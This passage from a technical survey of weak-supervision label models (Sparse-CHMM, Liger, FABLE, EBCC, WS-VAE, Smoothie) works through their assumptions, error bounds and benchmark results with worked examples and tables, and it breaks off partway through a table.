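| CoNLL 2003 (news) | 60.4 | 62.2 | 63.2 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| NCBI-Disease | 78.4 | 66.8 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals, diseases) | 80.7 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| LaptopReview | 73.3 | 73.6 | 73.3 | 75.9 | 72.4 |
| OntoNotes | 58.9 | 55.7 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 68.0 |

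Sparse-CHMM beats the strongest earlier label model on each dataset by 3.0 points on average. On CoNLL 2003, that model is ConNet, which Lan, Huang and colleagues (2019) presented in *Learning to Contextually Aggregate Multi-Source Supervision for Sequence Labeling*. ConNet also uses attention to weight the sources for each sentence. It scored 66.0 on CoNLL 2003 but scored lower than a majority vote on three of the other four datasets.

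None of the ablations holds a source's reliability constant across sentences while leaving the rest of Sparse-CHMM unchanged. The closest comparison is in the last column of the table. Sparse-CHMM scores higher than the model that uses the true averages on four datasets, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to its ability to adapt to each sentence. But its lead is less than half a point on three of those, and it trails by 3.1 points on OntoNotes. The two models also differ in other ways, such as their training stages.

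An ablation of the original CHMM suggests that much of its gain comes from modeling the order of the labels. Without the transition probabilities, but with source behavior that still varied by word, the model scored below a majority vote on three of four datasets and slightly below a standard hidden Markov model on all four.

Li and colleagues also compared the predicted reliability scores with the sources' actual F1 scores. The correlation was close to 1 on three datasets, which is impressive for a model trained without gold labels. But this comparison is between sources, so it shows only that the model learned which ones are better overall. A test of whether it also learned where each source works would compare a single source's scores on different sentences with how often it was right on them.

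## Accuracy by region of an embedding space: Liger

Liger estimates a separate accuracy for each source in each region of an embedding space by running the triplet method inside every region. Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Shoring Up the Foundations*. Unlike WeaSEL, Liger has no weighting network to train, and it estimates actual accuracies instead of relative weights. Liger also makes the sources vote more often, because a source that abstains on an input can copy its own vote from a similar input. Epoxy, an earlier method that Chen, Fu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Train and You'll Miss It*, also copied votes but did not use regions.

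### The procedure

In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues use the example of a rule that marks YouTube comments containing "rapper" as spam. The rule is right about a "Rapper/Singer from Estonia" who is advertising a new cover, but wrong about a fan who writes "hes an awesome rapper". Genuine comments on rap videos often mention rappers, so the rule might be accurate on other videos and inaccurate on those. Liger tries to find such groups from the comments' embeddings:

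1. A pretrained model turns every input into an embedding. Liger uses the model as it is, without further training.
2. If source i abstains on an input, Liger looks for the nearest input on which that source voted. If it lies within a radius rᵢ, the source copies its vote from there. Otherwise it still abstains.
3. The k-means algorithm divides the embeddings into s clusters by placing s centers and assigning each input to the nearest one.
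4. The triplet method runs inside each cluster C and gives source i an accuracy aᵢ(C).
5. Bayes' rule computes the label of each input from the votes, the accuracies in its cluster and the cluster's class balance, which is the share of its inputs that belong to each class.

In step 2, a rule that votes ham on "Love this song" because it contains "love" could also vote ham on "Amazing song". In Snorkel AI's *How Foundation Models bolster programmatic labeling* (2023), Mayee Chen gives the example of a sentiment rule for "awful" and "terrible" whose votes would spread to texts containing "horrible".

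With one cluster and no copied votes, Liger is the ordinary triplet method. With clusters that match the two halves of the two-halves dataset, it recovers the correct accuracies of 90% and 60%. Real clusters will be less exact. Suppose k-means puts 20% of each half in the wrong cluster. In the mostly strong cluster, the expected product of two votes is 0.8 · 0.64 + 0.2 · 0.04 = 0.52, so the triplet formula gives an accuracy of 86%, while the true average is 84%. In the mostly weak cluster, it gives 70%, while the true average is 66%. Both estimates are too high because each cluster still mixes strong and weak inputs, but they are much closer than the ordinary method's estimate of 79% for every input. When all three sources agree in the weak cluster, the label model's probability that they are correct falls from 98% to 93%, which is closer to the true probability of 86%.

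### Smoothness

Clusters and copied votes help only if inputs with similar embeddings have similar labels and the sources treat them similarly. Chen and colleagues state this as Lipschitz smoothness, which limits how fast a probability can change with distance. If f(x) is the embedding of x and ρ is the distance between two embeddings, the condition for labels is

|Pr(y = 1 | x) − Pr(y = 1 | x′)| ≤ K_y · ρ(f(x), f(x′)).

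The two probabilities can differ by at most K_y times the distance, so a smaller K_y means a smoother embedding. A second constant, K_λ, limits how fast a source's votes change when the true label stays the same, and a third, K₀, limits how fast its coverage changes. If a source is right 90% of the time at one point and 60% of the time at a point 0.1 away, K_λ must be at least 3.

Shin and colleagues call this a strong assumption. A keyword rule can easily violate it, because one added word can turn a correct vote into a wrong one while barely moving the embedding.

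### How many clusters

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the label model's error when sources don't copy votes. They measure the error by cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to the true label. Apart from terms that shrink faster than 1/n, the error is at most the sum of three parts:

- bias: 2d · (K_y + mK_λ + mK₀)
- variance: (ms/n) · [ 3α(1 − b²) / (8b²(1 − a²)) · (1/b⁴ + 2/b²) + 1 ]
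- irreducible error: the uncertainty about y that remains for someone who knows the input, the votes and the true accuracies.

Here m is the number of sources, n the number of inputs and s the number of clusters. The diameter of a cluster is the largest distance between two of its inputs, and d is the average diameter. The number a is the highest accuracy of any source in any cluster, on the scale from −1 to 1, and b is the lowest average product of two sources' votes in any cluster. The factor α is 1 if the sources always vote and grows as they abstain more.

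More clusters usually mean smaller diameters and less bias, but they leave fewer inputs for each estimate. Suppose three sources each vote on all 100,000 inputs and are right between 80% and 90% of the time in every cluster. Then a = 0.8 and b = 0.36, and the variance bound is about 0.016s. Suppose also that K_y + mK_λ + mK₀ is 0.5 and that the diameter is 1/√s, roughly what it would be if the embeddings filled a flat square.

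| Clusters | Bias bound | Variance bound | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 1.01 | 1.13 |

The sum is smallest at about 10 clusters. With eight times as many inputs, the best number would be about 40.

Real embeddings have many more than two dimensions, which makes clustering less effective. In ten dimensions, halving the diameter takes about 1,000 clusters, so a few clusters would hardly reduce the bias bound. A few clusters can still help if the inputs form separate groups.

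The variance bound is also very loose for weak sources. In the two-halves dataset, b is 0.04, and with two clusters the bound falls below 0.1 only after about 15 billion inputs. Yet about 60,000 comments per half would be enough to measure the agreement of 0.04 to within about 10%. The theorem is useful for seeing how each choice affects the error, but not for choosing the number of clusters.

Chen and colleagues checked the trade-off on synthetic data with two groups of 1,000 points and different source accuracies in each group. The error was lowest with two clusters. It was high with one cluster because both groups shared the same accuracy estimates, and high with four or eight because each estimate used too few points. The researchers drew the clusters along the true boundary between the groups, so the test doesn't show whether k-means would have found that boundary.

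### How far a vote can travel

Copying a vote is risky because the true label may change between the two inputs. Let M(r) be the chance that an input on which the source votes has an input with a different label within distance r, among those where the source abstains. If the source's original accuracy is a, its accuracy on the copied votes is at least

a − (1 + β) · M(r),

where β is the source's accuracy near such changes of label. For a source that is right 90% of the time everywhere, a and β are both 0.8. With M(r) = 0.1, the copied votes are right at least 81% of the time. With M(r) = 0.3 the guarantee falls to 63%, and with M(r) = 0.5 it no longer rules out votes that are worse than chance. A larger radius covers more inputs but raises M(r).

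A second theorem covers the benefit. Copying one source's votes lowers the irreducible error by at least

2p · (1 − q)² · ā²,

where p is the share of inputs that gain a vote, ā is the accuracy of the copied votes, and q is the average probability that the other sources already give to the correct label on those inputs. The guaranteed benefit is therefore largest where the other sources provide little information.

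Liger also estimates a single accuracy for a source's original and copied votes within a cluster, although the copied votes will often be less accurate. In the example above, it would give equal weight to votes that are right 90% of the time and votes that are right 81% of the time. Several sources can also copy from the same neighbor and all be wrong together, as in source bias mitigation. The theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the extended sources are still conditionally independent.

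### What Liger has to assume

The original triplet method needs the sources to beat chance only on average, but Liger assumes that every source beats chance in every cluster. This much stronger assumption excludes the worst failures that a method for varying accuracy might be expected to find. Suppose the "rapper" rule is right only 30% of the time in the cluster of rap videos, so a = −0.4. Liger's formula takes the absolute value and estimates an accuracy of 70%. The label model would then count the rule's votes in that cluster as evidence for a label when they are evidence against it.

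Liger also assumes that the class balance of each cluster is known. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues estimated it from the development set, which had 50 to 9,479 gold-labeled examples per task. A task with 50 examples and three clusters has about 17 gold labels per cluster, so an estimate of a true 50% class share would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

Liger also inherits the triplet method's assumption that a source has equal error rates on both classes, which can't be true of a source that votes for only one class. Chen and colleagues call their sources "unimodal", which apparently means that each votes for a single class. Two such sources either always agree or always disagree when they both vote, so every product in the triplet formula is 1 or −1. If all the sources were like this, the published formula would give each an accuracy of 100% in every cluster.

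Chen and colleagues also used the development set to choose the radii and the number of clusters. They first searched for the best common radius, then adjusted the radii of individual sources, and finally tried one to ten clusters. The best settings differed greatly between tasks. On the spam comments, most sources copied a vote only if the cosine similarity of the embeddings was at least 0.844, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. On a set of tweets, 0.2 was enough. In *Train and You'll Miss It*, using a single radius for all sources lowered Epoxy's scores by 3.0 points on average.

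### Six tasks

Three of the tasks use text: detecting spam in YouTube comments, classifying the sentiment of tweets about the weather, and identifying married couples in the Spouses task. The other three use video to recognize basketball, commercials in TV news, and rallies in tennis broadcasts. The embeddings came from OpenAI's GPT-3 for text and its image model CLIP for video frames.

The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 for the others. The linear classifiers take the same embeddings as input. One was trained on labels from the triplet method and the other on gold labels from the development set.

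| Task | Triplet method | Linear classifier, triplet labels | Liger | Linear classifier, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 83.6 | 92.3 | 95.0 | 94.4 |
| Weather | 78.0 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 90.0 |
| Spouses | 47.0 | 17.1 | 52.2 | 15.7 |
| Basketball | 27.9 | 48.9 | 69.6 | 79.3 |
| Commercials | 88.4 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 93.0 |
| Tennis | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

Liger beats the triplet method on every task, by 14.1 points on average. Basketball accounts for half of this gain. The 20-point gain on Weather is less certain than it looks, because the test set has only 50 tweets, each worth two points.

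The linear classifier in the last column is a relevant baseline because it was trained on the same gold labels that Liger used for tuning. On the five tasks other than Spouses, Liger averages 87.9 and the classifier averages 88.0. Liger's clear advantage is on Spouses, where only 7% of the examples are positive and the classifier almost completely fails.

Using the gold labels for both purposes works better. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Liger's labels together with the gold ones, and it averaged 83.1 over the six tasks, compared with 75.9 for gold labels alone. Excluding the Spouses task reduces the average gain from 7.2 points to 1.8.

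### Clusters or copied votes?

Chen and colleagues also tested each part of Liger without the other:

| Task | Triplet method | Clusters only | Copied votes only | Both | Clusters used with copied votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 83.6 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 2 |
| Weather | 78.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 3 |
| Spouses | 47.0 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 6 |
| Basketball | 27.9 | 21.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 2 |
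| Commercials | 88.4 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 3 |
| Tennis | 82.0 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 1 |

Clusters alone add 3.8 points on average, and copied votes alone add 13.1. The paper's text swaps these two averages, attributing the 13.1 points to clusters. When votes are already copied, adding clusters raises the average by only 1.1 points. It helps on four of the six tasks, and the improvement on one of them, Weather, is a single tweet.

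Basketball again has a large effect on the averages. On the other five tasks, copied votes alone add 7.3 points on average and clusters alone add 5.8. These gains mostly overlap, since adding clusters to copied votes brings only 1.3 more points.

This is likely because clusters also compensate for missing votes. When every source abstains on an input, Bayes' rule returns the class balance, which is the same for all such inputs if there is only one cluster. With several clusters, each has its own class balance, taken from the gold labels, so a comment without votes in a cluster that is 90% spam gets a 90% probability of spam. Copied votes leave fewer inputs without any votes, so the clusters' class balances then help less.

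So even the remaining 1.1 points may not come from varying accuracy. Testing this would require an ablation that keeps a separate class balance for each cluster but gives each source a single accuracy. Chen and colleagues don't report one, nor do they compare the accuracies estimated in each cluster with the sources' true accuracies there. On the available evidence, most of Liger's gain comes from better coverage, and letting accuracy vary contributes little.

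The sources' accuracies may still vary a lot within these datasets. The best number of clusters was between 1 and 6, so the regions were very coarse, and k-means groups inputs by overall similarity rather than by where a rule fails. The choice of cluster count was also unreliable. The paper's appendix lists 8 clusters for Spouses and 2 for Tennis, but the ablation lists 6 and 1. Using clusters only did worse than the plain triplet method on Basketball and Tennis, even though the search on the development set included a single cluster.

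### Better embeddings

Changing the embedding made more difference than adding clusters. Epoxy used older embeddings on the same six tasks, from BERT for text and from two image models, ResNet-101 and BiT-M, for video. The next table compares Epoxy's scores with those from copying votes in Liger's embeddings without clusters. Epoxy's video scores are those with BiT-M, the better of the two image models.

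| Task | Epoxy, older embeddings | Copied votes, newer embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 89.6 | 94.0 |
| Weather | 82.0 | 96.0 |
| Spouses | 48.4 | 50.0 |
| Basketball | 42.5 | 69.6 |
| Commercials | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| Tennis | 83.1 | 83.3 |

The newer embeddings add 8.0 points on average. More than half of this gain comes from Basketball, where the number of copied votes mattered less than their quality. With ResNet-101, copying raised the sources' average coverage from 49% to 63% and F1 by 3.4 points. With BiT-M, coverage rose only to 57%, but F1 rose by 14.6 points. With CLIP, coverage rose about as much as with BiT-M, but F1 rose by 41.7 points.

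Smoothness follows the same order. Chen and colleagues measured how often nearby video frames have different labels and found that CLIP's embeddings were smoother than those of BiT-M, ResNet-101 and raw pixels. Such measurements can help users choose an embedding, but they require gold labels.

For text, the wording of the input also affects smoothness. A sentence in the Spouses task may mention several people, and the dataset repeats it once for each pair, with labels that can differ. The embedding of the sentence alone is the same each time, so copied votes can't distinguish a married couple from two other people in the sentence. Chen and colleagues added a question about whether the two people are spouses. F1 was 48.5 without the question, 50.2 with it at the beginning and 52.2 with it at the end, which also gave the smoothest embedding.

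### An independent comparison

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022), in *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, compared Liger with other label models on four datasets, with 100 gold labels for each. Their own method links similar inputs in a graph and looks for a label f between 0 and 1 for each input, by minimizing

Σ w(x, x′) · (f(x) − f(x′))² + Σ αⱼ(x) · (f(x) − hⱼ(x))².

The first sum penalizes giving linked inputs different labels, with w = 1 for a link and 0 otherwise. The second penalizes labels that differ from hⱼ, the vote of source j. The weight αⱼ(x) sets how closely the label should follow that source. In one version, the weight is the source's estimated accuracy over the whole dataset. In another, it varies with the input, and a regression on the gold labels estimates it from the typical distance between the source's votes and the true labels near x.

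The table shows the test accuracy of an end model trained on each method's labels. MeTaL is a successor to data programming, and RuleCleaner's experiments also used it.

| Label model | YouTube | Text messages | Basketball | CDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet method | 87.8 | 94.8 | 70.2 | 67.7 |
| MeTaL | 87.4 | 96.2 | 82.1 | 68.0 |
| Liger | 88.7 | 96.1 | 81.0 | 67.3 |
| Graph, one weight per source | 90.3 | 96.3 | 83.1 | 68.1 |
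| Graph, weights that vary with the input | 87.8 | 96.6 | 82.0 | 69.0 |

Liger averages 3.1 points more than the triplet method it builds on, mostly because of Basketball. But MeTaL, which gives each source a single accuracy and doesn't copy votes, does slightly better than Liger on average. Some of Liger's gain in the original experiments may therefore come from making up for weaknesses of the triplet method that MeTaL doesn't share.

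Copying votes made the training labels more accurate on the text messages but less accurate on CDR. On the text messages, MeTaL labeled 48% of the training data and Liger labeled 96%. Counting an unlabeled message as half right, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 78.6%. On CDR, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 50.6%, which is no better than guessing. Pukdee and colleagues don't explain the drop, but in CDR, as in Spouses, examples with nearly the same text can have different labels, because one passage can mention several chemicals and diseases.

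Comparing the two graph versions also tests whether varying the weights helps, although the versions also estimate their weights in different ways. The version whose weights vary with the input did better on two datasets and worse on the other two, and averaged 83.9, compared with 84.5 for the version with one weight per source. On YouTube, its training labels were more accurate (89.5% compared with 84.0%), but the end model trained on them was 2.5 points less accurate on the test comments.

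## A mixture model steered by features: FABLE

Liger clusters the embedding space before it uses any votes, so its clusters may not match where sources fail. FABLE finds groups using the votes and the features together. It comes from the paper in which Zhang and colleagues also tested WeaSEL without gold labels. Each input belongs to each group with some probability, so the groups have no hard boundaries.

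### Several confusion matrices per source

Dawid and Skene described each source by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each possible vote. A spam rule's row for spam might be 80% spam votes and 20% ham votes, and its row for ham 5% spam votes and 95% ham votes. This lets a source be more accurate on one class than on the other, which the triplet method doesn't allow. But each source has only one matrix for the whole dataset.

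Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, gave each source several matrices. In their model, EBCC (enhanced Bayesian classifier combination), every input follows one of M hidden patterns, and each source has a separate matrix for each pattern. If πₖₘ is the share of inputs with true label k that follow pattern m, the probability of the votes λ₁ to λ_L is

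Pr(λ₁, …, λ_L | y = k) = Σₘ πₖₘ · Pr(λ₁ | k, m) · … · Pr(λ_L | k, m).

EBCC represents correlated sources by treating their errors as independent within each pattern but not overall. EBCC had the highest mean accuracy in a comparison of crowdsourcing methods on 17 datasets.

The two-halves dataset fits this formula with two patterns, each with π = 0.5. If a comment is spam, all three sources vote spam with probability 0.5 · 0.9³ + 0.5 · 0.6³ = 0.4725. If it is ham, the probability is 0.5 · 0.1³ + 0.5 · 0.4³ = 0.0325. Three spam votes therefore mean a 93.6% probability of spam, which is correct on average, whereas the single-accuracy model gives 98%. But EBCC doesn't use the text, so it gives 93.6% in both halves, although the true probabilities are 99.9% and 77%. It also couldn't learn these patterns from only three sources, because a single accuracy per source fits their votes equally well.

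### Predicting the pattern from the input

FABLE replaces the fixed share πₖₘ with πₖₘ(x), which depends on the input. If a comment's features indicate a 90% chance of the weak pattern, three spam votes give an 82% probability of spam. If the features indicate a 90% chance of the strong pattern, the same three votes give a 98.9% probability.

The features also help the model find the patterns. Two sources agree on 82% of the comments in the strong half and 52% in the weak half. If comments from the same half have similar embeddings, the model can connect this difference in agreement to the features.

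FABLE predicts the patterns with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that assumes similar inputs have similar values. Here the similarity is the cosine similarity between the inputs' features, which for text are embeddings from the language model RoBERTa. The process gives each input a score fₖₘ for every combination of class and pattern, and the shares are

πₖₘ(x) = σ(fₖₘ(x)) / Σ σ(f(x)),

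where σ squeezes a score into the range from 0 to 1 and the sum covers all the combinations. In a strict mixture, the shares for each class would add up to 1. Here they add up to 1 only over all classes together, so the shares for spam can outweigh those for ham. The features can then favor a label directly, regardless of what they imply about the sources.

### Fitting the model

Training starts from the majority vote. It then repeats three steps: computing how probable each label and pattern is for each input, updating the confusion matrices, and updating the Gaussian process. The last update has no exact formula in the original model, so Zhang and colleagues add three sets of auxiliary variables that make one possible. The procedure is approximate because it treats the uncertainty about each group of variables as independent of the others.

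Training takes a lot of computation because the Gaussian process compares every input with every other. With N inputs, each update inverts an N × N matrix for every combination of class and pattern. AG News has 120,000 news articles in four classes, so with FABLE's three patterns each update requires 12 inversions of a matrix with 14.4 billion entries. The computation for an exact inversion grows with the cube of N, so an inversion for AG News takes about 230,000 times as much as one for the 1,956 YouTube comments. Zhang and colleagues use an approximation that is at least ten times faster, but they still list scaling as a limitation.

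### An overwhelming prior

FABLE also starts with a built-in assumption about the sources, in the form of imaginary past votes. Under the paper's settings, each source starts with N × 3 × 1,000 correct votes per class and pattern, and with one wrong vote of each kind. For the YouTube comments, that is about 5.9 million correct votes. The real data add at most 1,956 votes, so a source's estimated accuracy can never fall below 99.9%.

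If the experiments used these values, FABLE could not have represented a source that is right 60% of the time. On the YouTube comments, a source that appeared always wrong would still get about half the weight of one that appeared always right. The labels would then mostly resemble a majority vote, with probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Zhang and colleagues ran EBCC with its default settings and don't report running it with FABLE's prior, so the difference between the two models may not come from the features alone.

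### When features help

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether FABLE gains more when the features predict where sources are right. They generated 50 datasets of 1,000 points each, with four classes and two features. There are eight sources, two per class, and each uses one feature. A source votes for its class if its feature is within a certain distance of the class average, and otherwise abstains. That distance varies randomly between one and three standard deviations.

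For each source, the FABLE paper measures the distance correlation between the features and whether the source was right. This statistic is 0 for unrelated quantities and also captures nonlinear relationships. Its average over the eight sources has a correlation with FABLE's gain over EBCC of 0.496 in the paper's introduction and 0.469 in its experiments section. By either figure, the dependence on features accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the gain.

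This experiment can't distinguish predicting where a source fails from predicting the class. Each source votes for only one class, so it is right exactly when the input belongs to that class, and any feature that predicts its correctness also predicts the label. The measure is also hard to use in practice because computing it requires gold labels, and Zhang and colleagues don't report it for real datasets.

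A second experiment varied the dataset from 1,000 to 20,000 points. EBCC became much less accurate as the data grew, while FABLE stayed as stable as the majority vote and was always more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the features keep the training from settling on a poor solution. The prior is another possible reason, since the number of imaginary votes grows with the dataset and would keep FABLE close to a majority vote at any size.

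### Eleven datasets

Zhang and colleagues also compared FABLE with nine other methods on 11 datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark collection for weak supervision. No method used gold labels, and the scores are for the labels each method produced, without an end model. The first seven rows show F1, and the last four show accuracy. The "One matrix" column shows results for iBCC, a Bayesian version of Dawid and Skene's model and the predecessor of EBCC.

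| Dataset | Majority vote | One matrix | EBCC | FABLE | WeaSEL | Denoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 72.19 | 66.74 | 74.18 | 73.96 | 67.99 | 83.61 |
| YouTube | 80.74 | 73.83 | 86.57 | 88.56 | 0.00 | 83.79 |
| Text messages (SMS) | 32.80 | 48.41 | 48.41 | 48.81 | 0.00 | 87.40 |
| CDR | 63.16 | 9.59 | 23.89 | 62.15 | 0.00 | 61.72 |
| Yelp reviews | 73.42 | 68.59 | 72.87 | 72.50 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
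| Commercials | 84.23 | 76.83 | 76.43 | 86.62 | 0.00 | 87.66 |
| Tennis | 83.82 | 83.64 | 83.67 | 83.63 | 77.32 | 19.71 |
| Questions (TREC) | 52.35 | 41.91 | 46.94 | 53.20 | 27.60 | 46.17 |
| SemEval | 78.35 | 73.53 | 73.53 | 74.32 | 30.19 | 67.12 |
| ChemProt | 47.96 | 31.84 | 33.80 | 48.35 | 31.84 | 45.54 |
| AG News | 63.85 | 25.00 | 55.94 | 62.74 | 25.00 | 50.49 |
| Average | 66.63 | 54.54 | 61.48 | 68.55 | 29.69 | 63.63 |

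FABLE has the highest average score, 1.9 points above the majority vote and 7.1 above EBCC. It has the best score on only one dataset, YouTube. In the full results, it is best or second best on five of the eleven datasets, although the paper's text describes this as most of them.

About two thirds of FABLE's lead over EBCC comes from CDR and ChemProt, a dataset on relations between chemicals and proteins. EBCC failed on both. On CDR, it gave one pattern far more weight than the others, so it was nearly equivalent to a model with one matrix per source. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is two sources that vote much more often than the rest, because such sources cover more varied inputs and may behave differently on different kinds of input. FABLE avoided the failure, but its scores on the two datasets are within about one point of the majority vote's.

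Nearly three quarters of FABLE's lead over the majority vote comes from the text-message dataset, where features contribute little. The model with one matrix per source already scores 48.41 there, and adding both patterns and features raises the score by only 0.40. On YouTube, features may account for the 1.99-point difference between EBCC and FABLE. On the other nine datasets, FABLE averages 0.2 points less than the majority vote.

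### WeaSEL and Denoise without gold labels

An F1 of zero means that WeaSEL correctly labeled no positive examples on those four datasets. The paper gives WeaSEL's average as 46.66, which leaves out the four zeros. WeaSEL also seems to have chosen the same label every time on two other datasets. Its 66.67 on the Yelp reviews is what a model would score by calling every review positive if half of them are, and its 25.00 on AG News is what a model would score by always choosing one of four equally common topics.

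Denoise's scores ranged from 87.40 on the text messages to 19.71 on Tennis. No source votes on roughly half of the text messages, but Denoise's classifier can still label them, which probably explains its large lead there. Without Tennis, Denoise would average 68.0 and FABLE 67.1.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the two methods' reliance on gold validation sets. But Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Weak Supervision with Variational Auto-Encoders*, also ran both methods without gold labels and got very different scores. WeaSEL reached an F1 of 91 on YouTube and 84 on the text messages, and Denoise reached 80 on Tennis. Tonolini and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT for text, and they stopped training after a fixed number of steps, 4,000 for WeaSEL. So these methods don't always fail without gold labels. The choice of network and the length of training probably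 matter too, but users can't easily tell which choices work without gold labels.

### Later models that use features

Tonolini and colleagues proposed their own label model, WS-VAE, for tasks with two classes. It is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each input into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the input from them. One of these numbers, y_c, represents the label by its sign. The decoder also has to predict the votes, using a temperature tⱼ for each source that depends on the compressed input:

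Pr(source j votes for the label) = σ( |y_c| / tⱼ ).

With |y_c| = 2, the probability is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 55% at a temperature of 10. Unlike WeaSEL, WS-VAE can treat all the sources as unreliable on the same input, because every temperature can be high at once. But temperatures are always positive, so it can't represent a source that is worse than chance on some inputs.

WS-VAE matched or beat the best other method on four of six WRENCH datasets and was one F1 point behind on the other two. The comparison did not include FABLE. When Tonolini and colleagues replaced half the votes on the YouTube comments with random ones, WS-VAE was still right about 80% of the time, compared with 65% to 71% for the other methods. This shows that WS-VAE is robust to noise, but not whether it can find where a source fails, because the random votes were spread evenly over the comments. Tonolini and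 colleagues also didn't test a version with one fixed temperature per source.

For images, *Fusing Conditional Submodular GAN and Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2023) extends the model of Boecking and colleagues and raises its F1 by 0.2 to 3.1 points on seven datasets. On DomainNet, however, the Dawid-Skene method, which uses one confusion matrix per source, scores higher than both. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) returns to the problem EBCC originally addressed. Instead of using the input's features, it models how language-model judges depend on one another, for example through shared prompts.

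The 2025 label model by Álvarez and colleagues gives a range for the share of inputs in any group that have a given label. The range runs from the lowest to the highest share allowed by any set of label probabilities that fits the sources' error rates. The model doesn't assume that sources err independently, but the error rates have to come from prior knowledge or a few gold labels.

Suppose someone runs this method separately on each half of the two-halves dataset, using the correct error rates of 10% and 40%. For comments with three spam votes, the share of spam would be between 97% and 100% in the strong half. In the weak half, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the sources make enough errors there for all of these votes to be wrong. If the method used only the overall error rate of 25%, the range would still be 0% to 100% in the weak half, but it would widen to 53% to 100%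 in the strong half. The lower limit is 53% because the strong half's comments with three spam votes make up 18% of the dataset, and the overall error rate allows unanimous wrong votes on at most 8.5% of the dataset.

With enough gold labels, a classifier can learn directly when to trust each source. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge whether passages from financial statements meet particular accounting rules. The models disagreed on 44% of the 20,000 pairs of passage and rule, and people labeled almost all of these disagreements. The researchers then trained a classifier on the models' stated probabilities and an embedding of the text. Its F1 on the disagreements, weighted by the size of the three classes, was 81.7, which is 14.6 points above a majority vote and 10.4 above the best single model. It also beat eleven methods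 that learn without gold labels. Always answering "not applicable" would score about 63. The classifier had about 7,000 human labels to learn from in each round of testing, a hundred times as many as ImplyLoss and ASTRA used for the question task.

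## Language models as sources: Smoothie and Embroid

Language models, unlike keyword rules, answer almost every input. But they often answer in free text, which makes simple vote counting impossible because two good summaries of the same article may have few words in common. *Smoothie* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces votes with distances between embeddings. It scores each model on each input without labels and returns the answer of the model with the best score, a task called routing. Embroid, an earlier method from the same group, corrects a language model's yes-or-no labels using the model's labels for similar inputs.

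### From distances to errors

Smoothie embeds each answer together with its input, using a small pretrained model. The correct answer would have an embedding too, but nobody knows it. Let eᵢ be the expected squared distance between model i's answer and the correct one, and δᵢⱼ the expected squared distance between the answers of models i and j. Only δᵢⱼ is measurable. If the models' errors average out to zero and are independent of one another, then

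δ₁₂ = e₁ + e₂.

As in the triplet method, adding a third model makes it possible to solve for each error:

e₁ = ½(δ₁₂ + δ₁₃ − δ₂₃).

Suppose δ₁₂ = 4, δ₁₃ = 6 and δ₂₃ = 8. Then e₁ = ½(4 + 6 − 8) = 1, and in the same way e₂ = 3 and e₃ = 5.

A model's score is d/(2eᵢ), where d is the number of embedding dimensions and eᵢ is the model's error, so a smaller error gives a higher score. With more than three models, Smoothie computes a model's score from every pair of other models and averages the results.

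Each model gives only one answer per input, so the expected distances must be estimated by averaging over several inputs. The global version averages over the whole dataset and gives each model one score. The local version averages only over an input's nearest neighbors, so a model's score can vary between inputs. Liger's clusters serve the same purpose, but in the local version every input has its own neighborhood.

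Global scores rank models fairly well when all inputs come from one task. Guha and colleagues tested the scores on seven text-generation tasks with two groups of models, one with 2 to 3 billion parameters and one with about 7 billion. The highest-scoring model was the best on four tasks in the smaller group and on five in the larger. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the model chosen from the smaller group answered 32.1% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than a randomly chosen model. A model chosen using 50 labeled examples answered 38.7% correctly. Small models answer most of these questions incorrectly, so their agreement probably carries little information.

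### When two models share an error

The formula depends on independent errors. Suppose models 1 and 2 tend to be wrong in the same direction, and let c be the expected dot product of their error vectors. Their answers are then closer together than their errors would suggest:

δ₁₂ = e₁ + e₂ − 2c.

Putting this into the formula gives e₁ − c for model 1, e₂ − c for model 2 and e₃ + c for model 3. The shared error makes models 1 and 2 look better than they are and the independent model look worse. If the true errors are 4, 4 and 3 and c = 3, the estimates are 1, 1 and 6, and the best model ranks last. In the extreme case, where models 1 and 2 give the same wrong answer, δ₁₂ = 0 and δ₁₃ = δ₂₃, so both have an estimated error of zero.

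Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would match a third of the time, but two related Llama models matched 97% of the time. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

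### Mixed tasks

Guha and colleagues tested the local version on a mix of three tasks: finding the answer to a question in a given passage, answering TriviaQA questions from memory, and extracting definitions from legal texts. The table shows accuracy. PairRM is a reward model that other researchers trained on preference data. The "labeled neighbors" method picks the model that did best on similar inputs among 50 labeled examples.

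| Method | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.7 | 65.4 |
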